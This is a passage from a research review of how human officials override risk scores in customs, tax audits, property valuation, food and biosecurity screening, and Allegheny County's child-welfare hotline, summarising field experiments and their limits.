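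On average, the advice cost about $250 per declaration and brought in about $441 in additional tax, but the researchers expected the overall return to be lower because inspectors used the advice less when more money was at stake.

### A randomised trial of comments and monitoring

Between October 2018 and February 2019, the same researchers ran a randomised trial on high-risk declarations, meaning those with a score of 8 or 9 or with valuation advice. GasyNet's software chose 24 declarations at random each day, and the customs risk unit had to write detailed comments on at least 18 of them, suggesting a price, referring to earlier shipments and telling the inspector which checks to do. Before the trial, GasyNet and customs officials had considered the unit dysfunctional, and it had often left comments out or copied GasyNet's. During the trial, its comments more than doubled in length and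 became much more likely to mention a price.

The researchers also attached a message to some randomly chosen declarations, telling the inspector that someone would evaluate how she handled them. This monitoring tag contained no information about the goods, so they could compare the effect of being monitored with the effect of having more information about the goods.

The next table gives the results for declarations without valuation advice. The first row shows the average for the comparison group, and the other rows show changes in percentage points. As before, the upgrade figures leave out declarations that were already in the red lane.

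| | Upgraded to red | Scanned | Fraud recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 25.2% | 20.9% | 3.2% |
| Detailed comments | +11.7 | +10.6 | +3.1 |
| Detailed comments that cited a price, weight or earlier shipment | +11.6 | +10.9 | +4.7 |
| Other detailed comments | +11.9 | +10.0 | −0.1 |
| Monitoring tag | +7.9 | +9.5 | +0.2 |

Detailed comments almost doubled the rate of fraud findings, raised tax collected by about 1%, and increased upgrades by almost half. Vague comments increased upgrades and scans about as much as detailed ones did, but didn't lead to more fraud findings. An agency that judged its inspectors by how many declarations they upgraded would have rated the two kinds of comment equally useful.

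This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result, because the trial didn't randomise how specific the comments were. The risk unit may have found it easier to cite a price when a declaration was obviously undervalued, in which case inspectors would have found more fraud in those declarations whatever the comment said. The researchers tried to correct for this by using differences between the three teams that wrote the comments and got similar results.

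For every 100 declarations with detailed comments, inspectors upgraded about 8 more than they otherwise would have and recorded about 3 more frauds, so most of the additional upgrades led to no fraud finding, even if they accounted for all the new ones. Clearance also took over a quarter longer. But the researchers found no sign that inspectors paid less attention to their other declarations, which is the main danger when upward overrides make a queue longer.

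Comments had no clear additional effect on declarations that already came with valuation advice. Either inspectors had already learned most of what they needed from the advice, or the sample was too small to detect a difference, since only 123 such declarations received comments.

The monitoring result is less certain than it might appear from the table. Only 196 declarations without valuation advice received a tag, and 46% of them had started in the red lane, compared with 29% of the comparison group. The increase in scanning is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes the researchers tested, and the increase in upgrades was never significant. The tags led to no detectable increase in fraud findings.

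Inspectors had little reason to fear the tags. The message didn't mention a penalty, and in an earlier survey only 6% of inspectors said customs punished unethical behaviour. The trial also followed a series of strikes and coincided with a presidential election, so inspectors may have expected new managers to take over before anybody acted on the evaluations. The result is therefore poor evidence about how inspectors respond to monitoring that has consequences.

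### Why inspectors did less when more tax was at stake

An honest inspector should be most careful with declarations where the state could lose the most money. To test this, Chalendard and colleagues looked at declarations with valuation advice and called them high-stakes if the tax due on the advised value was over $10,000.

Inspectors corrected badly undervalued declarations less when the stakes were high. When an importer had declared about half the advised value, inspectors raised the declared value by about 22% on average for low-stakes declarations and about 10% for high-stakes ones. Both corrected values were still far below the advised value. As undervaluation increased, the chance of a fraud finding also rose less than half as fast for high-stakes declarations as for low-stakes ones.

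When the declared value was close to the advised one, inspectors were somewhat more likely to record fraud in a high-stakes declaration than in a low-stakes one. The researchers' estimates imply that inspectors were less likely to record fraud in the high-stakes declaration once the declared value was more than about a quarter below the advised one. Inspectors seem to have been most lenient where an importer had the most to gain from a bribe.

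The researchers regard this as evidence of opportunism, which is plausible in this setting. An inspector earned about $11,000 a year, and only 23% of those surveyed thought their colleagues acted with integrity. Bribery is one possible explanation, but intimidation could be another, since nearly a third of inspectors said businesses regularly threatened them. Large importers may also be better at defending an invoice. The statistical evidence is moderate. The difference in fraud findings is not significant after correction for multiple tests, and the difference in value corrections is borderline. A similar analysis of the trial's detailed comments gave weaker results in the same direction.

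If the researchers are right, giving officers better information will improve a queue least where potential losses are greatest. An average effect, such as the 21.7-point increase in fraud findings, could then hide poor performance on the declarations that matter most for revenue.

### What a fraud record measures

In all these results, fraud appears in the data only if an inspector noticed it and chose to record it. When fraud findings rise after an inspector receives a price estimate, she may have become better at spotting fraud, or more willing to report fraud she would previously have ignored, because the estimate makes it easier for an auditor to catch her ignoring it. The researchers included the monitoring tags partly to separate these explanations, but the tags carried so little threat that the question remains open.

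Inspectors also had reasons to record small frauds. They received 5% to 20% of the fines they issued. At Toamasina, customs judged them partly by how often they found fraud in red-lane declarations and in those with valuation advice. An inspector could meet this target by recording a fraud and demanding only a small correction, which the researchers call "box-ticking". Before the trial, inspectors recorded fraud in 45% of declarations with valuation advice. The declared values were about 37% below the advised ones, but inspectors raised them by only about 12% on average.

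Some fraud records could be false, because an inspector can threaten an honest importer with a fraud finding to extract a bribe. The researchers thought this unlikely to explain their results, since evasion is so widespread in Madagascar that most recorded frauds are probably real. They also interviewed businesses before and after the trial and heard only isolated complaints that inspectors had used it to demand more money.

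The recorded fraud rate is therefore a poor estimate of the true problem rate, and a change in it doesn't directly measure better judgement. Tax collected is a useful second measure because a token fraud record adds little to it. Both measures improved with better information, so the improvement is more likely to be real, but inspectors controlled both.

### Overriding the choice of inspector

Inspectors' findings become even less reliable when somebody can choose which inspector handles a declaration. Chalendard and colleagues studied this steering at Toamasina by looking at overrides of the customs software's assignments. The software is supposed to give each new declaration to the active inspector with the fewest pending cases. Productive inspectors therefore receive more work, but no inspector should receive an unusually large share of the declarations from any one broker, an agent who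 handles customs formalities for importers.

The researchers compared each inspector's share of a broker's declarations with her share of all declarations at the port. Suppose an inspector handles one-sixteenth of the port's declarations, and a broker files 173 in half a year, the average number. By chance, she would receive about 11 of them, and would receive more than about 19 less than 1% of the time. Chance could not plausibly explain her receiving 40.

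The real test also allowed for uncertainty about how productive each inspector was. The researchers simulated the assignments thousands of times under different assumptions about productivity, and flagged a pair only if it met far more often than chance predicted under almost all of those assumptions. About 10% of declarations belonged to flagged pairs. A different statistical model, which allowed for the day of the week and the type of goods, gave almost the same result. The method flagged at most 1% of declarations that nobody had much reason to steer because they were exempt from tax or from inspection.

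An unusual pairing isn't proof of corruption, so the researchers looked at what happened to the declarations. Suppose an inspector's share of a broker's work is ten percentage points higher than expected. On average:

- the declarations had risk scores about half a point higher, and their initial prices were about 6% lower relative to the usual import price;
- inspectors cleared them about 20% faster, saving around four hours;
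- inspectors were 2.8 percentage points less likely to record fraud, compared with an average fraud rate of 8%.

The declarations were riskier, yet inspectors scrutinised them less. The researchers tested several innocent explanations, such as inspectors working faster with familiar brokers, being overworked, or handling declarations outside normal hours. None accounted for the pattern. The researchers never observed a bribe, but the port manager acknowledged that manipulation was common.

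The manager also openly reassigned about 6% of declarations. He was more likely to move a declaration if the software had first given it to an inspector who was not one of the broker's frequent partners, although the official reason for reassignment, an inspector's absence, should have made the moves more or less random. Fraud findings tended to rise when he took a declaration away from a frequent partner, but not when he gave one to a frequent partner. The records showed each reassignment, but its purpose became clear only when somebody compared the results of moves to and from frequent partners.

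The researchers estimated that tax from the suspicious declarations would have been 26% higher without the scheme, or almost $3,000 more per declaration. The lost tax equaled about 3% of all tax collected at the port. The estimate is rough because the researchers calculated what importers should have paid from prices that exporting countries reported. It also leaves out any deals with inspectors whom the software had chosen properly. Two inspectors accounted for more than half of the losses in a typical half-year.

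Like adverse waivers, this kind of override can make a good score look bad, because it sends risky declarations to inspectors who are unlikely to report problems. Keeping a record of the original score and lane would not correct the error, because the override changed neither. An analyst would also need to know who inspected each declaration and how that inspector was chosen.

### How manipulation returned

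After seeing an early version of these findings, the head of customs sanctioned some inspectors, suspended the head of the IT department and put GasyNet in charge of assigning inspectors. From 18 November 2017, GasyNet's own software chose inspectors at random. The suspicious pairings immediately became very rare, which supports the researchers' view that manipulation had caused them. Tax revenue per declaration also rose in the first few months.

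The pairings returned about four months later. Customs IT staff had found a way to switch off the automatic notices that GasyNet received for new declarations. While the notices were off, GasyNet couldn't assign inspectors, and customs staff could steer declarations as before. They withheld 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, or about 7%. Some of these were probably innocent, because switching off the notices affected every broker who filed during that time.

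The withheld declarations had risk scores 1.2 points higher than the others, and their initial prices were about 20% lower relative to the usual import price. They tended to go to the inspectors whom the brokers had favoured before the reform. Inspectors were especially lenient with withheld declarations from brokers who were their frequent partners. Among the declarations that GasyNet had assigned at random, unusual pairings of inspectors and brokers were rare and did not lead to lenient treatment.

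The fall and return of the pairings is stronger evidence than the original pattern because both followed changes in who controlled the assignment. It is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial because other changes were happening at the port at the same time, including a series of strikes.

GasyNet discovered the missing declarations by comparing its own list with customs' list of cleared declarations. Checking only the declarations it had assigned would have revealed nothing wrong. Customs eventually ended the manipulation with better IT systems, but the early gains in tax revenue had not lasted. The researchers estimate that total tax collected during the period would have been 2.6% higher if nobody had bypassed the random assignment.

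### Pakistan's trial of new risk software

The studies from Madagascar show how inspectors respond to information and bribes, but not how many problems remain in declarations they didn't examine closely. A trial in Pakistan could provide better evidence on this. Best, Dobermann and Hayat (2026) registered it as *Risk Management Software and Customs Enforcement in Pakistan*.

The country's revenue agency is deciding whether to buy new software to replace or supplement its existing risk system. Both systems score each declaration, and the existing one sorts declarations into red, yellow and green lanes. The trial then picks about 8,400 declarations at random from every lane and score range and sends them to the red lane, where officers must check the documents and inspect the goods. The officers don't see the original risk signals, so they can't be less thorough with declarations that were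 originally green.

This design deals with the selective labels problem because officers examine some low-scored declarations that nobody picked for looking suspicious. The researchers can then estimate how many problems each system would have missed and how many of its warnings were correct. Officers also can't use a lane change to hide the score's mistakes on these declarations.

A second part of the trial tests whether more information helps officers. The researchers randomly gave 48 of 96 officers access to the new software's screens, which show its recommended lane and any suspected errors in the product code, country of origin or value. The other 48 continue as before. They plan to compare the two groups on the declarations sent to the red lane and on ordinary ones, which still follow the usual procedures.

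The trial's results will still depend on officers' honesty and skill. Best and colleagues define risk by the gap between the importer's declared value and the officer's assessed value. If an officer misses an undervalued shipment or agrees to ignore it, the data will record the declaration as harmless. Random selection prevents officers from choosing which declarations to examine, but it doesn't guarantee that they examine them well. The registry entry, last updated in February 2026, lists the trial as ongoing, with an end date of 31 March 2026, and gives no results.

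## Do tax, food and biosecurity inspectors choose better than the score?

In Senegal, tax inspectors did better than a risk score at choosing which firms to audit, but a formula did better than officials at valuing buildings for property tax. Older evidence from US food imports and an Australian airport favours scores, but is more limited. None of these studies compares items that reviewers overrode with items they left alone, but they give some idea of when people are likely to know something the score misses.

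### Half the audits by inspectors, half by a score

Until 2017, Senegal's tax inspectors chose every firm they audited. They had rules of thumb, such as avoiding small firms, but no formula. *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, 2018) says that discretion lets inspectors use "soft" information that is in no database, but also leaves room for misjudgement, bias and corruption.

From 2018, the tax administration let researchers choose part of the audit programme with a risk score. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022), an early draft based on partial results, describes the method. The researchers merged four years of tax declarations with customs records, state payments to firms and, for recent years, reports of sales between firms. They calculated ten indicators from these data. Four were discrepancies, such as a firm declaring less turnover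 than its imports and government contracts implied. The other six were anomalies, such as a profit margin much lower than that of similar firms.

A larger irregularity earned more points. The researchers gave discrepancies more weight than low margins, because a low margin may only mean a firm had a bad year. They added up the points and ranked the firms within each tax centre. They chose this simple method over machine learning partly so that inspectors could understand it, and partly because the administration had few digitised audit results to train a model on.

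The 2019 programme covered 1,298 firms at seven tax centres. Some were due for a full audit, in which a team visits the firm and can request information for up to a year. Others were due for a desk audit, in which one inspector checks the firm's returns from the office. Inspectors chose half of the full audits, and the score determined the other half. Inspectors and the score each accounted for 40% to 45% of the desk audits, and the researchers drew the rest at random.

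Inspectors chose firms first. If the score then picked a firm already on their list, the researchers took the next firm in the ranking. This rarely happened, so the two methods picked largely different firms. The inspectors' lists marked the audits they had not chosen as "New methods", but inspectors couldn't tell from this label whether the score or chance had picked the firm.

### From 89% less evasion to 47%

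The main result of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) has changed between versions. The original abstract reported that algorithm-selected audits detected 89% less evasion than inspector-selected ones. The World Bank's revised abstract gives 47%, as does *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026), which contains the code behind the results. So 47% is the current figure, although the paper's listing in the research network CEPR's series still shows 89%.

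| Version | Algorithm-selected audits conducted | Evasion they detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 draft, partial data | Slightly less often | No significant difference in amount |
| 2024 seminar abstract | Less often | Similar amount |
| 2025, original abstract | 18 points less often | 89% less |
| Revised abstract and 2026 package | 17 points less often | 47% less |

The researchers had warned in 2022 that their results were preliminary and that they were still digitising better records by hand, which probably accounts for much of the change between 2024 and 2025. But neither the revised abstract nor the package description explains the fall from 89% to 47%. The completion gap moved by only one point, so the researchers may have changed how they measured or modelled the amounts, but this is a guess.

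For *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, a World Bank check of the package, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) ran the code on the confidential data and reproduced every table and figure in the main part of the paper. This is good evidence that the current results follow from the researchers' data and code, but it doesn't show why the earlier figure was different or whether the method is right. We can be more confident about the direction of the result than about its size.

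The revised abstract also reports that algorithm-selected audits were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. They may still have been cheaper to carry out, since the seminar abstract, *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Brockmeyer, 2024), described them as faster and less demanding of staff.

### The audits that inspectors never opened

An inspector who leaves one of the score's audits undone is making an informal downward override. Inspectors left the score's choices undone much more often than their own, by 17 points.

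This complicates any comparison of hit rates. Suppose each method selects 100 firms. Inspectors audit 70 of their own choices and find evasion in 42, and they audit 53 of the score's choices and find evasion in 29. The 70 is invented, but the gap between 70 and 53 is real. The hit rates are then 60% and 55%, about the difference the 2022 draft reported among audits that inspectors had started.

Nobody knows how many of the unaudited firms were evading tax. If none were, the true evasion rates would be 42% for the inspectors' list and 29% for the score's. If all were, they would be 72% and 76%. The hit rates alone therefore can't show whether the score's list was much worse than the inspectors' or slightly better.

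The answer depends on why inspectors left those firms alone. As with customs waivers, the score would look better than it was if inspectors skipped honest firms, and worse if they protected evaders. Inspectors preferred to open audits of larger firms, while the score tended to pick smaller ones, but the 2022 draft found a gap at almost every firm size. Brockmeyer's abstract also reports that observable differences between the firms could not explain the gap.

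One result in the draft suggests that inspectors skipped some firms partly because they were reluctant to do the work. For randomly chosen desk audits, the researchers gave inspectors either a readable spreadsheet of the firm's data or a list of its three main warning signs. This made inspectors more likely to start the audit but did not significantly increase what they found. If inspectors had been skipping firms only because they knew them to be honest, this help should have made little difference to whether they started.

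Inspectors could also have put less effort into audits selected by the score, even after opening them. The administration told them to treat all cases equally, but the experiment did not change their pay or career incentives, and the researchers acknowledge that effort may have differed. The 47% gap may therefore reflect unopened audits and lower effort as well as the score's worse choices.

How much each contributes depends partly on whether the 47% is an average over all selected firms or only those audited. With the completion rates in the example, unopened audits alone would reduce detected evasion by 24%. If the 47% covers all selected firms, the audits that took place among the score's selections would have found about 30% less evasion each. If it covers only audited firms, the loss per selected firm would be about 60%.

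Inspectors couldn't tell the random desk audits from those selected by the score, so any reluctance towards "New methods" should have affected both equally. Comparing the two groups would therefore show whether the score was better than chance, though not whether it was better than the inspectors.

### What the inspectors knew

The researchers attribute the inspectors' advantage to their expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. Part of that expertise was simply choosing larger firms. In the 2022 draft, the firms that inspectors chose declared 53% more turnover on average than the firms the score chose. If both groups evaded tax at the same rate, the firms the score chose would yield about 35% less evasion. With the completion rates in the example, the total shortfall would be about 50%, close to the current estimate.

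That calculation mixes preliminary results with an invented completion rate, so it can't show what caused the gap, but it does show that inspectors could detect far more evasion in total without being better at recognising evaders. Inspectors targeted larger sums, while the score rated firms as riskier if they declared low turnover. An administration that cares mostly about revenue could add firm size to its score instead of relying on inspectors' overrides.

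Some evidence suggests that better software would not have closed the whole gap. According to the 2025 abstract, even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately. While designing the score, the researchers had built an early machine-learning model, which predicted past evasion about as well as the simple indicators. Both results are weaker evidence than a trial of such a model would be, because past audits mostly covered firms that inspectors had picked.

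The score performed better where it had more data. In the draft, its choices were more likely than the inspectors' to lead to a finding of evasion among the roughly 28% of taxpayers with customs, procurement or similar outside data, but less likely among the rest. Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019) had already asked, when registering the trial in *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, whether the right amount of discretion depends on how much outside information is available. That makes the result more convincing than a pattern noticed after many comparisons, although it comes from the partial data.

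### Whose last choices are worse?

The experiment compared the inspectors' top choices with the firms that scored highest. It could therefore overstate what an administration would lose by filling half of the programme by score instead of leaving it all to inspectors' discretion. Inspectors filling the whole programme would presumably start with the firms they suspected most, so the high-scoring firms would replace later picks that they suspected less.

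In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues studied tax audits of Italian sole proprietors. They estimated that replacing the tax authority's least promising 10% of audits with the same number chosen by an algorithm would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. The estimate is based on past audits, so it doesn't allow for auditors who leave the algorithm's cases unopened, as in Senegal.

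The Italian and Senegalese results are compatible. The Italian researchers had tax returns for all sole proprietors, which should help an algorithm, and they replaced only the weakest audits. By the displacement rule, inspectors can choose better than a score on average even if the score should replace a tenth of their choices.

### When a formula valued the buildings

In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) tested the opposite kind of reform in Dakar, Senegal. The tax administration was carrying out its first digital property census, and officials had to estimate what each building would rent for. The researchers randomly divided 94 small neighbourhoods, with over 41,600 properties, into two groups. Officials used their own judgement in one group, while in the other a formula calculated the rental value from satellite images and building features that officials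 recorded on site.

For the second group, the researchers also calculated values with a formula that used only location and built area, with no input from officials. They then compared the values from all three methods with certified estate assessors' valuations of 2,289 of the properties. The table shows how much smaller the formulas' errors were than the officials', and how much tax would be due on the most valuable fifth of properties under each method.

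| | Officials' judgement | Formula using officials' records | Formula alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in valuation error | – | 45% | 56% |
| Tax as a share of rental value, top fifth | 1.7% | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The tax code implies a rate of 8.6% for that top fifth, so even the best method set the rate too low. When officials used their judgement, owners in the cheapest fifth faced a rate of 3.8%, more than twice the rate for the most expensive fifth. Similar buildings also received quite different bills, and differences between valuers explained about a third of the variation in the errors.

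The mixed method was less accurate than the formula alone because officials entered some of the building features wrongly. These entries could change a valuation without anyone overriding the formula. To measure how much its staff influence a score, an agency would have to check the data they enter as well as the decisions they reverse.

Knebelmann and colleagues found that officials undervalued expensive buildings mostly because they didn't know what the buildings were worth. They found little support for corruption as the reason. When they showed officials photographs of properties and asked for a value, the officials undervalued the expensive ones in much the same way, though they had nothing to gain. The officials also gave the same building a 31% lower value if the researchers described its owner as retired. Whether they had met the owner in the field made little difference.

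### Why the score lost one contest and won the other

A building's location and size are visible from above and explain much of its rental value, but tax evasion depends on what a firm has hidden. An inspector who specialises in one industry or district may know which businesses keep false accounts, while the score can reflect only what appears in a declaration or in someone else's records.

The two groups of staff also had different jobs. Each tax inspector had to name only a limited number of suspicious firms and could skip any she knew nothing about, so knowing a lot about a few firms was enough. It would not have been enough for the census officials, who had to value every building on the street. Staff who override a score selectively are more like the tax inspectors in this respect, provided they step in only where they have particular knowledge.

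Skill probably mattered too. Knebelmann and colleagues describe the audit staff as highly skilled, whereas the field officials had less training and lower pay than the assessors whose valuations were the benchmark. The formulas also had an advantage over the audit score because the researchers could calibrate them on 4,916 assessor valuations. Nobody had a comparable list of firms whose true evasion was known, so the researchers set the audit score's weights by judgement.

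The benchmarks differ in whom they favour. The audit experiment measured success by the evasion that inspectors themselves detected, so a lazy or hostile inspector could make the score look bad. In the property experiment, the assessors took no part in the comparison, but the formulas had learned from assessors' valuations and might have copied their habits. To address this, the researchers tested the formulas on properties they had not used for calibration, and calibrated new versions on property values from their own surveys. The new versions were less accurate but still better than the officials. Only one assessor had visited each property, so the study can't show how much the assessors would have disagreed with each other.

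The property result is easier to interpret than the audit result. In the audit experiment, it is hard to separate the effect of inspectors' better choices from the effect of how they handled cases they hadn't chosen.

### US food imports

PREDICT, the FDA's tool for ranking imported products by risk, gives weaker evidence about human judgement. GAO's *Imported Food Safety* (2016) analysed data from fiscal years 2012 to 2014. Food with higher risk scores was more likely to be physically examined, and examiners were more likely to find that it broke safety or labelling rules.

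That pattern suggests the score tracked real risk. But the FDA physically examined only about 1% of imported food, so selective labels could distort the violation rates, especially if reviewers examined low-scored food mostly when something else looked wrong.

Knowing that the score works isn't enough to judge whether reviewers, who decided what to release, improved on it. The FDA would also need the violation rates among low-scored products that reviewers sent for examination and among high-scored products that they let through.

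Reviewers also have fewer chances to step in than they used to. In 2014, before a new US import processing system was in place, software released 26% of entries without manual review. In 2016 it released 62% of lines, the separate products that make up an entry. The comparison is rough because the unit changed, but the FDA was asking reviewers to look at fewer low-risk products, and they can't make upward overrides on products they don't see.

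GAO's results are for 2012 to 2014 and may not describe the rules in use today. When GAO followed up in 2017, the FDA was still developing ongoing measures of PREDICT's performance and a way to test new rules on live data before relying on them.

### Passengers at Sydney airport

Australian biosecurity officers look for undeclared items, such as fruit or uncooked meat, that could bring in pests or disease. They normally decide whose luggage to check after looking at the passenger and the arrival card. For about two months in 2015, staff at Sydney airport instead screened everyone who arrived on one particular flight. *Statistical profiling to predict the biosecurity risk presented by non-compliant international passengers* (Lane, Gao and colleagues, 2018) used the results to compare ways of choosing whom to check.

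Of the 3,361 passengers, 6.5% had undeclared material. Because staff had screened everyone, the data did not have the selective labels problem. The researchers built statistical models from age, sex and details on the arrival card, such as occupation and reason for travel, and tested each model on passengers left out of its training data. They then simulated screening the passengers with the highest predicted risk.

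Officers' manual selection found 1.3 times as many offenders as the same number of random checks. The best models found up to 50% more than the officers did. At this flight's base rate, 1,000 random checks would find about 65 offenders, officers would find about 85, and a model would find up to about 127. The models found more offenders than the officers as long as the airport screened no more than half of the passengers.

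The comparison with officers is the weak part. The 1.3 came from a separate survey of other passengers, among whom offences were more common, and the researchers assumed that officers would have done equally well, relative to chance, on this flight. They might not have, because some of the officers' skill could lie in knowing which flights are risky, which doesn't help in choosing among passengers on the same plane. The models were also never used to select passengers in practice, and no officer tried to improve on a model's list. The study, like GAO's, is too old to show how current profiles compare with current officers.

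It does suggest why officers may have learned so little from experience. In normal operations, the airport recorded a passenger's details only when staff found something undeclared. An officer might remember that several recent offenders were students, for example, but the records wouldn't show how many students had carried nothing undeclared. The census included those passengers, so the models could learn from them.

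### When private information outweighed the score

The best evidence comes from comparisons within each Senegal experiment, where the staff and the benchmark stayed the same. Inspectors chose better than the score among firms with no outside data, but worse among firms that had it. In Dakar, officials did relatively well on the cheapest properties, which they were less likely than the formula to overvalue. They also came closer to the formula's accuracy when they had met the owner or when the building had a tenant. In both experiments, people added most where they could learn something the database lacked.

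Knebelmann and colleagues therefore suggest that a government worried about overcharging poorer owners could leave the cheapest fifth of properties to officials, who had shown some skill with that group, and use the formula for the rest. The government would presumably need the formula's values first, to know which properties were in that fifth.

Comparing the studies supports the same conclusion, though less firmly because they also differ in many other ways. Senegal's tax inspectors specialised in particular industries or areas. Airport officers had only a short time with strangers, and their selections were only slightly better than chance. But at Toamasina, customs had most reason to distrust inspectors and brokers who met unusually often, so private information helps a queue only if the inspector uses it on the agency's behalf.

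The audit experiment provides better evidence for upward overrides than for downward ones. Audits of firms that inspectors chose themselves uncovered a lot of evasion. But inspectors also passed over some firms the score had selected, and because nobody audited those firms, the experiment did not show whether the inspectors were right to skip them.

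## Can reviewers tell when a score is wrong?

For more than a year, a software fault gave hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, wrong risk scores for some families reported to them for possible child abuse or neglect. The workers still investigated many families whose scores were too low, so they were not relying on the score alone. But this doesn't prove that they noticed the errors, or that their overrides were usually right.

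Studies of child-protection hotlines bear on three claims that are easy to confuse: that workers can spot a faulty score, that their overrides make decisions more accurate, and that children do better when workers can see a score. Any of these could be true without the others. Workers might catch every faulty score but overrule so many sound ones that their decisions get worse. A score that nobody follows might still help children if seeing it prompts workers to think harder about the case.

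### How the Allegheny score works

Child-protection agencies call a report of possible abuse or neglect a referral. Workers usually either "screen in" a referral, which sends an investigator to the family, or "screen out" the referral, in which case the family often never hears about it.

In August 2016, the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which turns hundreds of items from government records into a triage score from 1 to 20. Its first version contained two statistical models. One predicted whether the agency would remove a child from home within two years if workers screened the referral in. The other predicted whether somebody would report the child again within two years if workers screened it out. Workers saw only the highest score that either model gave any child in the referral.

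For most referrals the score was only advice, so there was no automated assignment to override. But a removal score of 18 or more triggered a flag called "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, a supervisor could screen the referral out after documenting the reasons, which is a formal downward override. Supervisors did this for 21% of flagged children, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022).

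### When the software showed the wrong score

The fault made some database queries return zero, so the software could treat a family with several earlier referrals as having none. Most scores were still close to what they should have been, and the wrong ones were usually too low. Workers didn't know about the fault, but they could look up the correct records themselves.

Researchers could not ethically show hotline workers wrong scores on purpose, so the accident gave them a rare chance to see how workers respond to such errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the "shown" score on the worker's screen with an "assessed" score recalculated later from the correct records. If workers had simply followed the screen, referrals with the same shown score would have been equally likely to lead to an investigation, whatever their assessed score.

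Among referrals with a shown score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the others. The investigations suggest that these were good choices. The agency opened a case and offered services for more than half of the underscored referrals that workers screened in, compared with 15% of the others they screened in.

Workers also seemed to resist some scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all flagged referrals, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake.

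The tool did change workers' decisions, which matters because workers who ignored the score would also pass this test. In a later version of the paper, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that the screen-in rate rose from 65% before the tool to 77% afterwards for referrals that qualified for a flag, and fell from 61% to 49% for all others.

But workers could have made these decisions without noticing an error. Suppose two families both have a shown score of 12, but one should have had 18 because the software missed three earlier referrals. A worker who has read the records and listened to the caller will probably worry more about the family with the missed referrals, whether or not the 12 seems odd to her. Even before the tool existed, workers' decisions closely followed the assessed score. The fault therefore shows that workers kept using other evidence, but it doesn't show that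 they could tell a good score from a bad one.

The assessed score can also be wrong about a child. It is what the model would have produced with the right data, and even then the model makes mistakes. We can't learn from the fault how well workers spot these mistakes, which are the only kind left once the software works properly.

### What the later analysis changed

The 2020 paper mostly compared percentages, while Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the type of allegation, the time of year and the worker who took the call. They also found that the size of the fault was partly predictable from the family's records, so the underscored families may have differed from other families in ways that made them riskier.

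The results support that suspicion. Among referrals with the same assessed score, the odds that workers would screen one in were about 1.7 times as high if its shown score was too low. If workers had only corrected for the error, they would have treated both kinds of referral alike. They apparently had good reason to screen in more of the underscored referrals, because the odds that an investigation would lead to services or reopen an old case were nearly three times as high for those referrals.

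The later analysis had less encouraging results for false alarms, though only 41 referrals were wrongly flagged. Workers seemed more likely to screen these in than similar referrals without a flag, and the resulting investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result was statistically significant by the researchers' standard, but together they hint at automation bias, the tendency to follow a recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

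This is compatible with the 2020 finding that workers were more likely to override a mistaken flag, because the two papers made different comparisons. The earlier paper compared wrongly flagged referrals with all flagged ones, while the later one compared them with similar referrals that had no flag. Workers who gave the flag some weight, but didn't trust it completely, would produce both results.

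The sample is too small to show whether workers could recognise a mistaken flag. If the 2020 analysis also had about 41 wrongly flagged referrals, the 57% figure would have a margin of error of around 15 points, so the difference from 66% could easily be chance. There is good evidence, however, that workers made up for scores that were too low.

### Do experienced workers catch more errors?

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that workers may have coped well with the fault because many of them had learned the job before the tool arrived. If so, the county might lose this protection as those workers left.

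Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) tested this idea in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* by comparing 11 senior workers, who had screened at least 300 referrals before the tool arrived and at least 300 after, with 16 junior workers who started after it arrived. They also looked at 49 temporary staff. (Lingwei Cheng, who co-wrote this paper, is not the Hao-Fei Cheng who led the study of racial disparities.)

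Senior workers followed the score slightly less than junior workers did. When other recorded features of a referral were the same, each extra point on the score raised the chance that it would be screened in by 0.8 percentage points for senior workers and 1.1 for junior workers. Temporary staff followed the score about as much as senior workers did, so experience may not be the whole explanation.

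But senior workers were no better at compensating for the fault. Among referrals without a flag, the chance of an investigation was higher when the score was too low than when the same score was correct, by about 14 percentage points for senior workers and 15 for junior ones. An agency therefore can't assume that staff who disagree with the score more often are better at recognising its errors.

Across all referrals, workers adjusted less for scores that were too high. A score that was too low raised the chance of an investigation by about 12 percentage points, while one that was too high reduced it by only about 4. The errors may have been smaller when scores were too high. A simpler possible explanation is that a caller who describes a bruise gives the worker a reason to investigate a family with a low score, while it is hard to prove over the phone that a family with a high score is safe.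 Workers may also fear missing an abused child more than making an unnecessary visit.

Supervisors in the study said they sometimes gave more complex cases to experienced workers, which could explain some of the differences. Cheng and Chouldechova also stress that they had no reliable record of which children had been maltreated, so they could not say whether following the score more closely led to better or worse decisions.

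### A smaller racial gap than the score alone

Workers' decisions were less racially unequal than decisions based on the score alone would have been. Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical rule that screened in every child in a referral scoring 15 or more. They used the corrected scores and left out referrals in which workers had no choice.

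| Share of children screened in | Black | White | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

The 9-point gap is often best compared with the 11.3-point gap before the tool, since the county never based decisions on the score alone. By that comparison, the change was small. Fogliato and colleagues counted referrals instead of children and used a somewhat different sample. They found a 9-point gap both before and after the tool was introduced, and a 15-point gap for the score alone.

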